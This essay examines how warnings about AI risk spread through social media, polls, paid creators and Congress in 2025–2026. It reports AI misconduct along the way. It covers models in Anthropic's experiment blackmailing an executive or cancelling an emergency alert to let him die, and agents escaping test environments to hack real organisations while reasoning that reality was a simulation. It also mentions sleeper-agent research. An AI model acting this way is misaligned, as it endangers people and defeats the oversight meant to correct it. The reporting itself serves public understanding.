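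One explanation is that insiders confirmed what Coxon wrote. Paddo argues that companies had met earlier resignations with silence, whereas confirmation from Hubinger and others turned Coxon's claim into a disclosure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called it a preference cascade, in which people voice a private view once others have done so. Coxon's account fits this, since he wrote that executives expressed fears in private that they softened for the press.

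Much of the view was already public. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20%. In July 2026, over 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, so Pachocki's call for caution in September revealed little new. Hubinger's number and his remark about the missing plan probably surprised the public more, but they would be part of a preference cascade only if he had been holding them back. Dated posts or internal surveys from before September could show whether he and his colleagues had changed what they believed, what they were willing to say, or neither.

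It is also hard to tell whether the endorsements caused the attention or followed it, because colleagues are more likely to comment on a thread that is already getting attention. An hourly record of the opening post's views would help. A sharp acceleration after Hubinger's reply would support paddo's explanation, while a steep rise in the 83 minutes before the reply would count against it.

Another explanation is that Coxon planned the release well. The timing of the newspaper story suggests that the Journal had agreed to hold it until he was ready, and three AI policy accounts quote-posted the thread within 15 minutes. Coxon gave a series of interviews the same day. Paddo considers this normal for anyone leaving a company with a message, which seems right. Planning can explain a fast start, but showing that the thread was part of a hidden campaign would take more evidence, such as payments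 or instructions. Critics also made unproven allegations of financial links to fellowships for safety advocates. Paddo calls those allegations thinner and notes that nobody has answered them.

The public may also have been more willing to listen. During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, repeats a theory that OpenAI's incident, in which agents hacked the website of the AI company Hugging Face, gave people a concrete example of AI going wrong. Worries about jobs and data centres may also have made people more receptive. Gallup (2026), in polling published before the thread, found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from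 73% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 62% to 75%.

This explanation best fits the contrast with Sharma, who resigned from the same company only seven months earlier, before the summer's incidents. But Coxon's bluntness, the newspaper exclusive and the endorsements also differed, and comparing three resignations can't separate their effects. Luck probably played a large part too. The country singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously, which nobody could have predicted from the text of the thread.

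### Objections to the claim and attacks on Coxon

Gary Marcus, who had earlier criticised excited readings of METR's graph, rejected both Coxon's prediction and many of the attacks on him. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that Coxon could testify to a view that was common, though presumably not universal, at OpenAI and Anthropic, and treats Hubinger's reply as corroboration. But he doubts that people at these companies have much expertise outside their technical work. He argues that even if machines were superintelligent and wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how they would overcome human resistance and kill everyone. He had found the best-known attempt, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, unconvincing on this point.

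That is a serious objection to a confident forecast, but a weaker one to a probability of just over 10%, because someone can expect to lose to a much stronger chess player without being able to predict the moves. But a chess player's rating comes from thousands of games, and no comparable record exists for conflicts between humans and superintelligent machines. Hubinger's figure shows how worried he is, but outsiders can't check it the way they can check METR's curve. Marcus's headline also rules out extinction only by 2030, so it doesn't cover the later years of Hubinger's decade.

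Marcus also claims that a decade of such warnings has enriched the companies, because investors put in billions more each time someone predicts doom. The warnings and the investment did grow together, but AI also became much more useful during those years, so investors had an obvious reason to fund it anyway.

Some of the attacks on Coxon were false or had no real evidence behind them. Marcus reports that critics lied about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic, called him a Democratic operative in a thread, and described him as an entry-level employee. Marcus calls the last description absurd because Coxon had spent over two years on a technical team at OpenAI.

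It is still reasonable to ask how long Coxon worked at Anthropic. Paddo cites a report that he joined in July 2026 but says he was there for four months, which can't be right if he left on 8 September. The political scientist Ian Bremmer wrote that he was surprised Coxon could reach such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job", which would fit a start in late July. So Coxon spent most of his three years at OpenAI, and he was a weaker source on Anthropic than his opening post may have suggested. Hubinger's confirmation makes this less important. Bremmer's post had 20,300 views when Osterhout reproduced it, about one for every 8,000 views of the post it criticised.

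### Paid messages about AI

Much of the paid persuasion about AI is fairly open, though Coxon's critics suspected hidden money. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley for experienced online creators. During the programme, 60% of their posts must be about AI's effects on society, which can include workplace automation as well as catastrophe.

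Organizations can reach many more people by paying video creators. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British non-profit, received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a creator drew 1.6 million views, about 200 times as many, and an episode of the science channel SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. Another non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, has funded 30 projects to develop AI safety content and plans to spend $100,000 a month.

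Sponsorship raises reach, $m$ in the visibility formula, without changing how many people hold the view. Hank Green, who made the SciShow post, told the Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone, though he took the opposing arguments seriously. A viewer could easily have counted him as another scientist raising the alarm. If several channels take their material from the same organisation, they also resemble the fifty accounts with one source, even if their presenters are otherwise independent.

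On the other side, Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump have backed super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. These groups want few restrictions on the industry, and they call safety advocates "doomers" and accuse them of holding back American progress and promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. David Sacks, who attacked the blackmail study, has launched his own super PAC.

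The accusation about Anthropic is partly based on fact. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the AI safety movement's most influential donors, were early investors in the company. That is a good reason to disclose their interests, but it doesn't show that the groups they fund write policy for Anthropic's benefit. Some members of the movement have the opposite worry. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the Inquirer that many people in it might be too close to AI companies to propose measures that would hurt those companies.

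The Inquirer gives budgets and view counts for the safety groups but not for the super PACs, so its article can't show which side pays for more of what the public sees. Their spending is also hard to compare because a sponsored video has a public view count, while a political committee may run advertisements in a few districts to influence one election.

Creators have reasons to exaggerate even when nobody pays them to. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about Anthropic's blackmail experiment. The video did badly at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. The detail was almost certainly the server-room scenario, so the new title referred to the part of the study that the researchers had called extremely contrived.

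News stories can also make experts seem to agree that the risk is low. The Inquirer states that most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species, but it cites no survey. The statement may be true if "imminent" means the next few years, but readers could take it to mean that most experts dismiss the risk. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, however, more than half of the researchers gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

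### Polls before and after the thread

If the thread changed public opinion, answers to the same question should differ before and after it. The longest suitable series is from YouGov, which asks Americans how concerned they are that AI might bring about "the end of the human race on Earth". The table combines respondents who were very or somewhat concerned. The 95% margins of error are calculated from sample size alone, and weighting would make them somewhat wider.

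| Dates of interviews | Adults | Concerned | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% | ±0.7 |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% | ±2.2 |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% | ±2.8 |

The 2023 figures come from one-day polls in April (YouGov, 2023) and November (YouGov, 2023). The last figure comes from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, which reports a longer survey with the same wording. Concern fell by ten points in twenty months, far more than chance would explain, though part of the fall may reflect the other questions people answered in the longer survey. Because the series can move this much without a famous post urging Americans to worry less, it is poorly suited to detecting the effect of a single thread.

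Concern later rose, mainly among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in September 2026. If liberals make up about 30% of adults, their 19-point rise alone would raise the national figure by almost six points.

That rise may not be connected with Coxon, because the interviews may have taken place before he resigned. YouGov's article appeared alongside a link to "this week's" Economist/YouGov poll, which had run from 28 to 31 August, but this only hints at when the interviews took place. Even if they took place after he resigned, the comparison is with 2023, and ChatGPT's spread, a change of president and the summer's hacking incidents all happened in between.

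A political gap had begun to appear before the thread, when a YouGov survey found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race. The question didn't specify AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* reported a wider gap on a different question. In its poll from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. The wider gap could come from the thread, the different question or the longer trend. Prominent politicians don't divide so neatly by party, since the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within two days of Coxon's resignation.

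Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That is 27 points higher than YouGov's 46% from April 2023, but the two polls asked different questions. It is much easier to agree that something could potentially threaten survival than to worry that it will end the human race. YouGov also had a fifth answer, which 13% chose, while almost everyone in Quinnipiac's poll picked one of four levels of concern. Leaving out the people who gave the fifth answer raises YouGov's figure to about 53%, which accounts for about a quarter of the gap.

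Quinnipiac did repeat a question about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53% of Americans thought it would do more harm, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed since its March survey (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). The hacking incidents and Coxon's thread both came between the two surveys. People can become more afraid of extinction without changing their minds about AI in daily life, but this is still one of the few proper before-and-after comparisons.

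The September poll also suggests that Americans had not simply adopted Coxon's concerns. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reported similar results. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they wanted to slow development rather than stop it. A CBS News (2026) poll conducted from 13 to 15 May had a margin of error of 2.7 points. If the September poll was equally precise, results for a question asked in both polls would have to differ by nearly four points before sampling error became an unlikely explanation.

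### How wording can look like a trend

Before the thread, estimates of how many Americans expected AI to destroy humanity varied widely. A Yahoo News/YouGov survey in October 2025, cited by SmarterArticles, found that 53% thought it at least somewhat likely. In a poll from late May and early June 2026, the online magazine The Argument found that about a quarter of voters considered extinction from AI likely. Different questions and the surveying of voters instead of all adults are a much more plausible explanation for the gap than fear halving in eight months. Anyone who compared The Argument's figure with a September poll worded like Yahoo's would have found a large but spurious "Coxon effect".

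People also answer such questions rather freely, and presumably don't act on every answer they give. When YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction in an earlier poll, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 70% said the same about nuclear weapons and 25% about an alien invasion. In the same poll, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them, so the worry isn't limited to people with no experience of AI.

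People can express concern about AI in a poll without thinking about it much. The Argument found that only 6% of voters ranked AI among their top two issues. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, told the Inquirer that the public ranked existential risk lowest of the AI concerns the group had studied, below job losses and effects on human relationships. The foundation wants people to worry more, so it has some interest in reporting that they don't yet worry enough, but its finding is consistent with The Argument's.

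Headline writers then reword the findings again. In mid-September, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of people in a poll saw at least a moderate risk. Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) the same day. Two days later, Landymore (2026) wrote about a Politico poll in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. These stories probably concern the same poll, although only Landymore's summary names Politico. People can see a moderate risk without being terrified of it.

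### Why one thread can't take the credit

In the same few weeks, among other events, Amodei published his essay on 12 September, politicians in two countries called for limits on AI, and the summer's hacking incidents were still fresh news. A September poll measures the combined effect of all of them. Attention to the subject also affects when pollsters ask about it. Two days after the thread, YouGov's *the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human life* (2026) asked the British public whether such an outcome was realistic. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also appeared in response to that week's warnings. Polls prompted by frightening news tend to measure concern when it is near a peak, and it takes a follow-up some weeks later to tell whether it stayed there.

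Worry about AI was already growing before the thread. Gallup's figures on jobs had risen, and YouGov reported in June 2025 that Americans were increasingly likely to expect AI to affect society negatively. But the share of Americans who felt cautious about advances in AI barely changed, from 53% in the survey from late 2024 to 54% in March and April 2026 (YouGov 2026). A rise after September would suggest that the thread had an effect only if it exceeded the existing trend, which differs from question to question.

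The size of the effect would also have to be plausible. If 30% of American adults saw or heard about the thread, and it alone raised national concern by five percentage points, one in six of the people it reached would have had to change their answer. That is a shift of about 0.33 standard deviations if opinion was evenly split. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, seven weeks of X's ranked feed moved political opinions by 0.12 standard deviations. People may hold weaker views about AI than about politics, so a larger effect is possible, but a single thread would need to be unusually persuasive.

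A survey that happened to be running on 8 September would be a better test of the effect of Coxon's thread than asking people whether they had seen it. People who already worried about AI were more likely to come across the thread, read it and remember it, so those who had seen it would seem more frightened than others even if it had no effect. With the survey, researchers could compare people who answered in the days just before the thread with similar people who answered just after, when little else had changed. They would still be measuring the combined effect of the thread, the newspaper story, Hubinger's reply and Anderson Cooper's interview.

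## How claims reach lawmakers

Lawmakers leave better records of what influenced them than the public does. They question witnesses in transcribed hearings, cite documents in letters and introduce bills on known dates. If an official names a claim about AI as a source or reason for an official act, that shows a link between the two. A link is likely if the act's timing and content both fit the claim and other causes explain the act less well. The fact that the act came after the claim is not enough to establish a link.

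### A question about the blackmail experiment

On 25 June 2025, Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, testified before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. According to the hearing transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), Clark raised the blackmail experiment himself. He told members that Claude Opus 4 had tried "in some scenarios" to blackmail an executive, that Anthropic had produced this behavior in an extreme experimental situation, and that it had not yet been seen in the real world.

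Clark's summary was fairer than most headlines, but "some scenarios" is a mild description of a 96% blackmail rate in the main version. He also said that models from every major AI company showed similar behaviour. That is true of leaking documents, but Meta's model never blackmailed anyone when given the same prompt as the others.

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, then asked about the server-room scenario, in which a model could cancel an emergency alert and leave the executive, Kyle, to die.

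| | Krishnamoorthi's question | The study | Clark's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What Anthropic tested | An AI it had created, named Alex | Ten existing models, each playing a character named Alex | "Our models" |
| What happened | Alex saved itself and "essentially" killed Kyle | Most of the models cancelled the alert in more than half of their runs | "Sometimes they take actions" that need study |
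| How realistic it was | "Another experiment" | A scenario the researchers called extremely contrived | "Extreme circumstances" and "edge-case scenarios" |

Krishnamoorthi replied, "So the answer is yes", and Clark said, "Correct." Krishnamoorthi had asked about one AI making one choice, although ten models had been tested and their results varied. Clark accepted that simplification in his final answer. His qualifications are in the transcript one answer earlier, but a short clip could easily leave them out. Members get five minutes each for questions, so they have a reason to press for a yes or no.

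Neal Dunn, a Republican, asked about an earlier version of the test, which he had read about in Clark's newsletter. He stressed that it was an experiment, which is the most important caveat, but he was unsure whether the model was ChatGPT or Claude. He asked whether he should worry that his computer might use his banking data against him. Clark told him not to worry, because AI companies do this research and publish it openly. That conclusion doesn't follow, because publishing research about a danger doesn't remove it. Dunn then asked whether Chinese AI could behave one way for months and then another. Clark said that Anthropic's research had shown such "sleeper agents" to be possible and that they were very hard to find, and Dunn replied that he wasn't sure he felt a lot better.

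The transcript shows that both members had heard of the study, largely through Anthropic. Clark wrote the newsletter that Dunn cited, and Krishnamoorthi mentioned an earlier meeting at which Clark had told him about another use of Claude. The transcript doesn't establish that the study affected legislation. Krishnamoorthi said he was working on a bill to require advanced AI to be "aligned with human values", but he announced it before he mentioned the experiment, straight after playing a clip he said came from *The Matrix*. Clark did use the blackmail result to argue for more federal money for testing AI models.

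Accounts of the hearing then fed back into online discussion. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger thezvi quotes a commentator who called the hearing "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history" and praised Dunn's reply. Thezvi mentions that Krishnamoorthi asked about the recent results but doesn't reproduce the exchange about Kyle. Readers of that post would have learned that Congress was becoming worried, but not that one member had an exaggerated idea of what the study found.

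### A senator and a sceptic

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a cyber-espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude to do most of the work. It said it had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. Common Dreams reported that Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, quickly warned about unregulated AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that want rules written to hurt their competitors. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* and The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* report the exchange.

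LeCun accused Anthropic of wanting open models regulated out of existence, and his own employer released such models. Security specialists quoted by The Stack made the more useful criticism that Anthropic had published no technical traces of the attack, such as web addresses and the digital fingerprints of files. Threat reports usually list these so that other organisations can search their own networks for them. Without them, outsiders couldn't confirm how much of the attack Claude had carried out by itself, which was the new part of the claim. The rest was easier to believe, because the security firm Volexity had published a report in October, with such traces, on suspected Chinese attackers who used language models.

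Congress took the report seriously anyway. On 26 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) cited the report by name when it asked Anthropic to testify at a hearing. Senators Hassan and Ernst cited it page by page in a letter to the National Cyber Director and asked for answers by 9 January. Both letters cite Anthropic's document directly, which shows that the report reached lawmakers but is no evidence that the argument on X affected either letter. The House committee also attributed the account to Anthropic instead of stating it as established fact, which is about as careful as a reader can be without the technical evidence.

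### The dispute over open models and biological weapons

LeCun's complaint about dubious studies and open models had a precedent. In 2023, people argued about whether AI companies should release open models, which anyone can download and modify. Some feared that such a model might help someone make a biological weapon. That year, in *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn checked every citation about biological risk in a policy paper on the subject and judged that none provided good evidence for the paper's conclusion.

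According to 1a3orn, the best citations were to statements by Anthropic, which relied on data that nobody outside the company could see. The others ultimately depended on one experiment without a control group. A control group matters because people can already find a lot of biology online. If 40% of people with a chatbot find a piece of dangerous information, and 38% of people with only a search engine find it too, the chatbot has added two percentage points. Without the second group, the chatbot would seem responsible for the whole 40%.

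Many replies to *Propaganda or Science* accepted much of its criticism. An employee of SecureBio, the organisation behind the experiment, agreed that none of the papers showed that existing language models increased the risk. A co-author of the policy paper called the criticism of its biological sources valid.

1a3orn described the policy paper as an argument for banning powerful open models, but commenters pointed out that it didn't recommend banning existing ones. The paper stated in a footnote that it was not claiming existing models were already too risky. It recommended that developers assess future models and be willing to withhold the dangerous ones. 1a3orn conceded having paid too little attention to this difference, but objected that the paper discussed dangers at some indefinite point in the future and then recommended action soon. That objection seems fair. Weak evidence about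 present models doesn't disprove a future danger, but citing it doesn't support acting now either.

In the comments, one person defended treating the paper as typical of the field because "lots of AI policy people" had praised it as thoughtful. Another commenter checked and found that all four people cited were its co-authors. One of the four added that they had mostly just said they were pleased to have contributed.

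Some of the evidence may be too dangerous to publish, which is a harder problem. The SecureBio employee argued that researchers in this field often hold their views partly because of facts they can't responsibly share, such as a realistic route to recreating a deadly virus. The reply was that anyone who wants laws passed based on secret information must be especially careful with the reasoning they do publish, and should pay trusted opponents to examine it. METR's reviews of Anthropic partly resemble that arrangement, since the reviewers saw evidence that the public could not.

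Some of the suspicion arose because Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had funded much of the research. But 1a3orn cited a paper for the opposite view, that knowledge isn't the main obstacle to making such weapons, and its author was based at an institute Open Philanthropy had also funded. An employee of another organisation it funded said the funder almost never asked for work on a specific subject. These replies are evidence against the idea that Open Philanthropy ordered the conclusions, though a funder can still influence a field by choosing whom to support.

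It is unclear whether any of these papers influenced the government. A White House executive order requested a report on open models, and one commenter called this a foreseeable consequence of such research. Unless drafts or officials' testimony show what the order's writers had read, we know only that the order came after the research. The same discussion included a prediction that the government might well ban open models more capable than GPT-4 within two years. Two years later, LeCun was still warning that such a ban could happen.

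The scientific question has also changed since 2023. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes a researcher who expects AI agents to start operating specialised biological software on a user's behalf. A finding that an early chatbot gave users little more help than a search engine wouldn't show how much such an agent would help them.

### What members of Congress said about Coxon's thread

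Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action within three days of Jacob Coxon's resignation thread of 8 September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan special committee on AI. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session.

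Even Democrats did not all respond the same way. One senior committee member, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of people who make them. A count of that week's public statements would have missed this view, which colleagues might not have welcomed. One anonymous remark isn't enough to tell how many others agreed.

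Republican leaders disagreed with one another. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, told reporters that "guardrails there make sense to me", referring to the most advanced models (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*, 2026). President Trump called the danger a "hoax". Senator Thom Tillis objected to that word but wanted the industry to regulate itself first, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies could "self-police" and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China.

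### Bills that came before the thread

The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited the thread with bringing Thune, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar together on one bill, which it said a decade of hearings could not do.

The dates contradict most of this. In late July, Thune told Reuters that he had been working on the legislation "for quite a while" (*‘AI could kill all humans’*, BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Aides told Roll Call that it built on a bill that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress. Cruz might have joined later, but he had already scheduled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, then cancelled it to focus on child safety.

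The table lists the main proposals that people discussed in the week after the thread.

| Sponsors | What the bill would do | Did it exist before the thread? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz | Require developers to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models | Yes, in draft |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Set up a testing programme at the Energy Department | Yes |
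| Obernolte and Trahan | Require large developers to publish safety frameworks, and override state laws on AI development for three years | Yes |
| Lieu and Moran | Require a "kill switch" and let the government order shutdowns | Yes |
| Sanders and Casar | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | Announced afterwards |
| Kennedy | Require a kill switch | Announced afterwards |

Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills across both chambers. With so many pending, at least one would have advanced shortly after almost any week of alarming news.

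The Senate draft also doesn't match the thread well. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays the draft's terms from Reuters, which got them from Senate aides and others involved in the talks. Companies could challenge a blocked release in federal court, and the bill would override state AI laws. Cruz said it was about catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Coxon had warned about a race to build superintelligence, so a bill written in response to him would probably have dealt with AI escaping human control. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill does cover loss of control, but they introduced it before Coxon resigned.

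The attention is more likely to have influenced the two proposals announced afterwards, but Sanders and Kennedy may already have had drafts ready and used the attention to release them. Dated drafts would show whether the proposals were written before the attention began.

### The thread or the summer's incidents

Congress's alarm has a strong explanation other than the thread. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, Anthropic reported that its models had hacked three real organisations during security tests. On 10 August, four weeks before the thread, Casar (2026) and 21 other House members wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, asking for the logs and calling for oversight hearings, a full investigation and federal safeguards. Their letter describes the incidents in detail and cites Anthropic's disclosure and newspaper reports in its footnotes, which shows the link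 between the two.

The letter is also unusually precise about a safety finding. Anthropic had classified the incidents as operational failures rather than misaligned behaviour, arguing that the models had mistaken the real internet for a simulation. Its evidence seemed to be the models' written reasoning. The members pointed out that Anthropic's own research had found that such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour, and asked whether the company had tested the models' beliefs in any other way. So at least some congressional offices can describe a technical result accurately and apply it to a new case.

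In a second letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) called Anthropic's reply insufficient. He noted that one model, Mythos 5, had correctly recognised that its action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then reasoned its way to the conclusion that they were not. Anthropic had found the three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and he also asked about that review, including which models and periods it covered. The thread appeared six days later.

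In August, before the thread, Casar wanted hearings, an investigation and safeguards. By 10 or 11 September, after it, he and Sanders were planning to ban superintelligence. The thread may have influenced him, but so may Anthropic's unsatisfactory reply, which he received in between.

Other lawmakers kept citing the incidents after the thread. According to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" hacking public websites had "removed lingering doubts" when they pressed for a vote on their bill. But stated reasons aren't always the real ones. Even if a former employee's fears prompted the letter, a senator may find a documented break-in easier to defend as grounds for a law.

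In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote that the incidents and the whistleblowers' accounts together required a strong response. The groups added that it "should now be clear" that the most advanced systems posed substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks. The letter was published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The incidents were good evidence that companies could lose track of what their models were doing, but much weaker evidence about extinction, on which researchers disagree widely in surveys. The campaigners therefore presented a contested conclusion to lawmakers as settled.

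The thread seems to have led a wider group of people to speak out. BNN Bloomberg reported that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from AI company staff and included lawmakers who rarely speak forcefully in these debates. Many of them named Coxon or his colleagues, which links their statements to the thread. The attention probably also revived existing bills, as Solender reports. But Congress had been in recess for much of August, soon after the companies disclosed the incidents. Some members might have spoken up in September anyway, once they were back in Washington and reporters were asking about AI.

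Comparing names would help separate the two causes. The thread probably added little if nearly everyone who called for action after it had already signed a letter or made a statement about the incidents, and probably mattered more if most were newcomers. Checking the newcomers' stated reasons would improve the test, since some may have responded to the thread only because the hacking had made its warning believable.

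### From momentum to a stalled bill

The excitement produced little legislation. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. By 16 September, the window for action before the November elections was "essentially shut", according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. On 29 September, they reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the elections.

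The House had only a few working days left before a six-week recess. Senators disagreed about who should run safety tests and whether federal rules should replace state laws. Trump opposed new restrictions, and neither party had united behind a plan. These obstacles had little to do with whether members believed Coxon. A thread can persuade many members that something must be done without helping them agree on what to do. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected none of the bills she covered to advance.

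Also on 29 September, the White House and leading AI companies signed an accord of voluntary commitments. The month's alarm probably contributed, since Johnson had said two weeks earlier that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to a meeting. It is unknown how much of that alarm came from the thread and how much from the incidents. The signing is poor evidence that Coxon had changed Trump's mind, because Trump had called the danger a hoax and didn't want Congress to legislate, and a voluntary accord was consistent with both positions.

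### Misjudging what voters think

Lawmakers respond partly to what they think their voters want, and they are often wrong. Broockman and Skovron found in 2018 that American politicians in both parties tended to overestimate how conservative their constituents were. In 2019, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found that senior congressional staff also misjudged constituents' opinions. McGregor found that same year that journalists used Twitter posts to represent public opinion, although the people who post there are not typical of the public.

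None of this research was about AI, but it suggests how a vocal minority could influence staff twice, first through its posts and again through news stories that treat those posts as public opinion. Phone calls can mislead an office in the same way. A House district has roughly 760,000 people, so 1,000 calls about a frightening thread would seem like a lot but could come from about one constituent in 760.

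Claims about support for AI regulation can suggest more agreement than exists. Greg Landsman, a House Democrat, told Solender that "everyone, including the industry, wants to be regulated". Several AI companies had asked for rules, but some industry money was going to political committees that opposed such rules. Mark Beall, another witness at the 2025 hearing, was more careful, telling members that polls showed the public was concerned and wanted federal safeguards. But his statement left out how much voters care. Few of them ranked AI among their top issues in The Argument's poll, which may help explain why Republican leaders felt able to wait.

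Researchers could measure these errors for AI fairly cheaply by asking congressional staff what share of their constituents support a particular safety bill, then polling the same districts with the same wording. If staff who spend more time on X made larger errors, that would be some evidence that online discussion misleads them, though those staff might also differ from others in other ways.

### Channels that bypass social media

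Lawmakers learn much of what they know about AI safety outside public feeds. Companies brief them privately, as Clark had briefed Krishnamoorthi. Committees call witnesses, and campaign groups send letters. Officials also read long essays. *AI #117*, a thezvi post, advised readers to write their essays because someone such as Vice President J. D. Vance might read them. If Vance's reading affected policy, the effect is hard to see in the administration's later opposition to AI laws.

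These channels can give a few people even more influence than X does, because a committee may hear only three witnesses in a morning, while a post competes with thousands of others. In the visibility formula, a witness has a very large reach $m$ among the few people who write laws. Clark testified as a witness, wrote a newsletter that one member cited, and was a guest at another member's private meeting. He mostly described his company's research accurately, but members who heard about a study from him in all three places had only one source for it.

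Government institutes can reduce that dependence. Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed on 4 August that agents running on an Anthropic model had targeted real people and organisations in one of its tests, and the 22 House members cited this within a week without having to rely on Anthropic for the information. The International AI Safety Report can't respond to an online thread within days, but a member's staff could also use it to check whether a study that a witness favours is typical.

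The American equivalent is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Clark wanted more support for it. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it". His bill would legally require that testing, so that Congress would receive results even if no company volunteered them and nobody resigned publicly.

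## How AI differs from climate science and medicine

Researchers have studied false impressions of expert opinion for much longer in climate science than in AI, and they did similar work on COVID-19. Most of these studies compare the actual level of expert agreement with the apparent level. Several teams have measured expert agreement on the cause of climate change and got almost the same answer. For most AI safety findings, nobody has measured expert agreement, so it isn't clear that lessons from climate science and medicine apply.

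### Counting agreement on climate change

The famous 97% figure comes partly from *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues, 2013). The researchers read the abstracts of 11,944 climate papers from 1991 to 2011 and found that 32.6% endorsed human-caused warming, 0.7% rejected it, 0.3% were uncertain about the cause and 66.4% took no position. Among the papers that took a position, 97.1% endorsed human-caused warming. When the researchers asked authors to rate their own papers, the figure was 97.2%.

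A paper about rainfall in one region has little reason to restate what causes global warming, so leaving out two-thirds of the papers is less suspicious than it sounds. The economist Richard Tol raised other objections in *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016). He said that the team had not tested for systematic differences between the people rating the abstracts, and that many abstracts were unaccounted for. He was disputing the method rather than the conclusion, and *24 errors*, a reply to his criticism, quotes him as having "very little reason to doubt that the consensus is indeed correct".

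A later review, *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change* (2021), found four sceptical papers in a sample of 3,000 and put agreement above 99%. Most of the apparent rise from 97% comes from dividing by all papers, including those that take no position, though scientists may also have come to agree more. The same calculation on Cook and colleagues' figures gives about 99%, because only 1% of their abstracts rejected human-caused warming or were uncertain about it.

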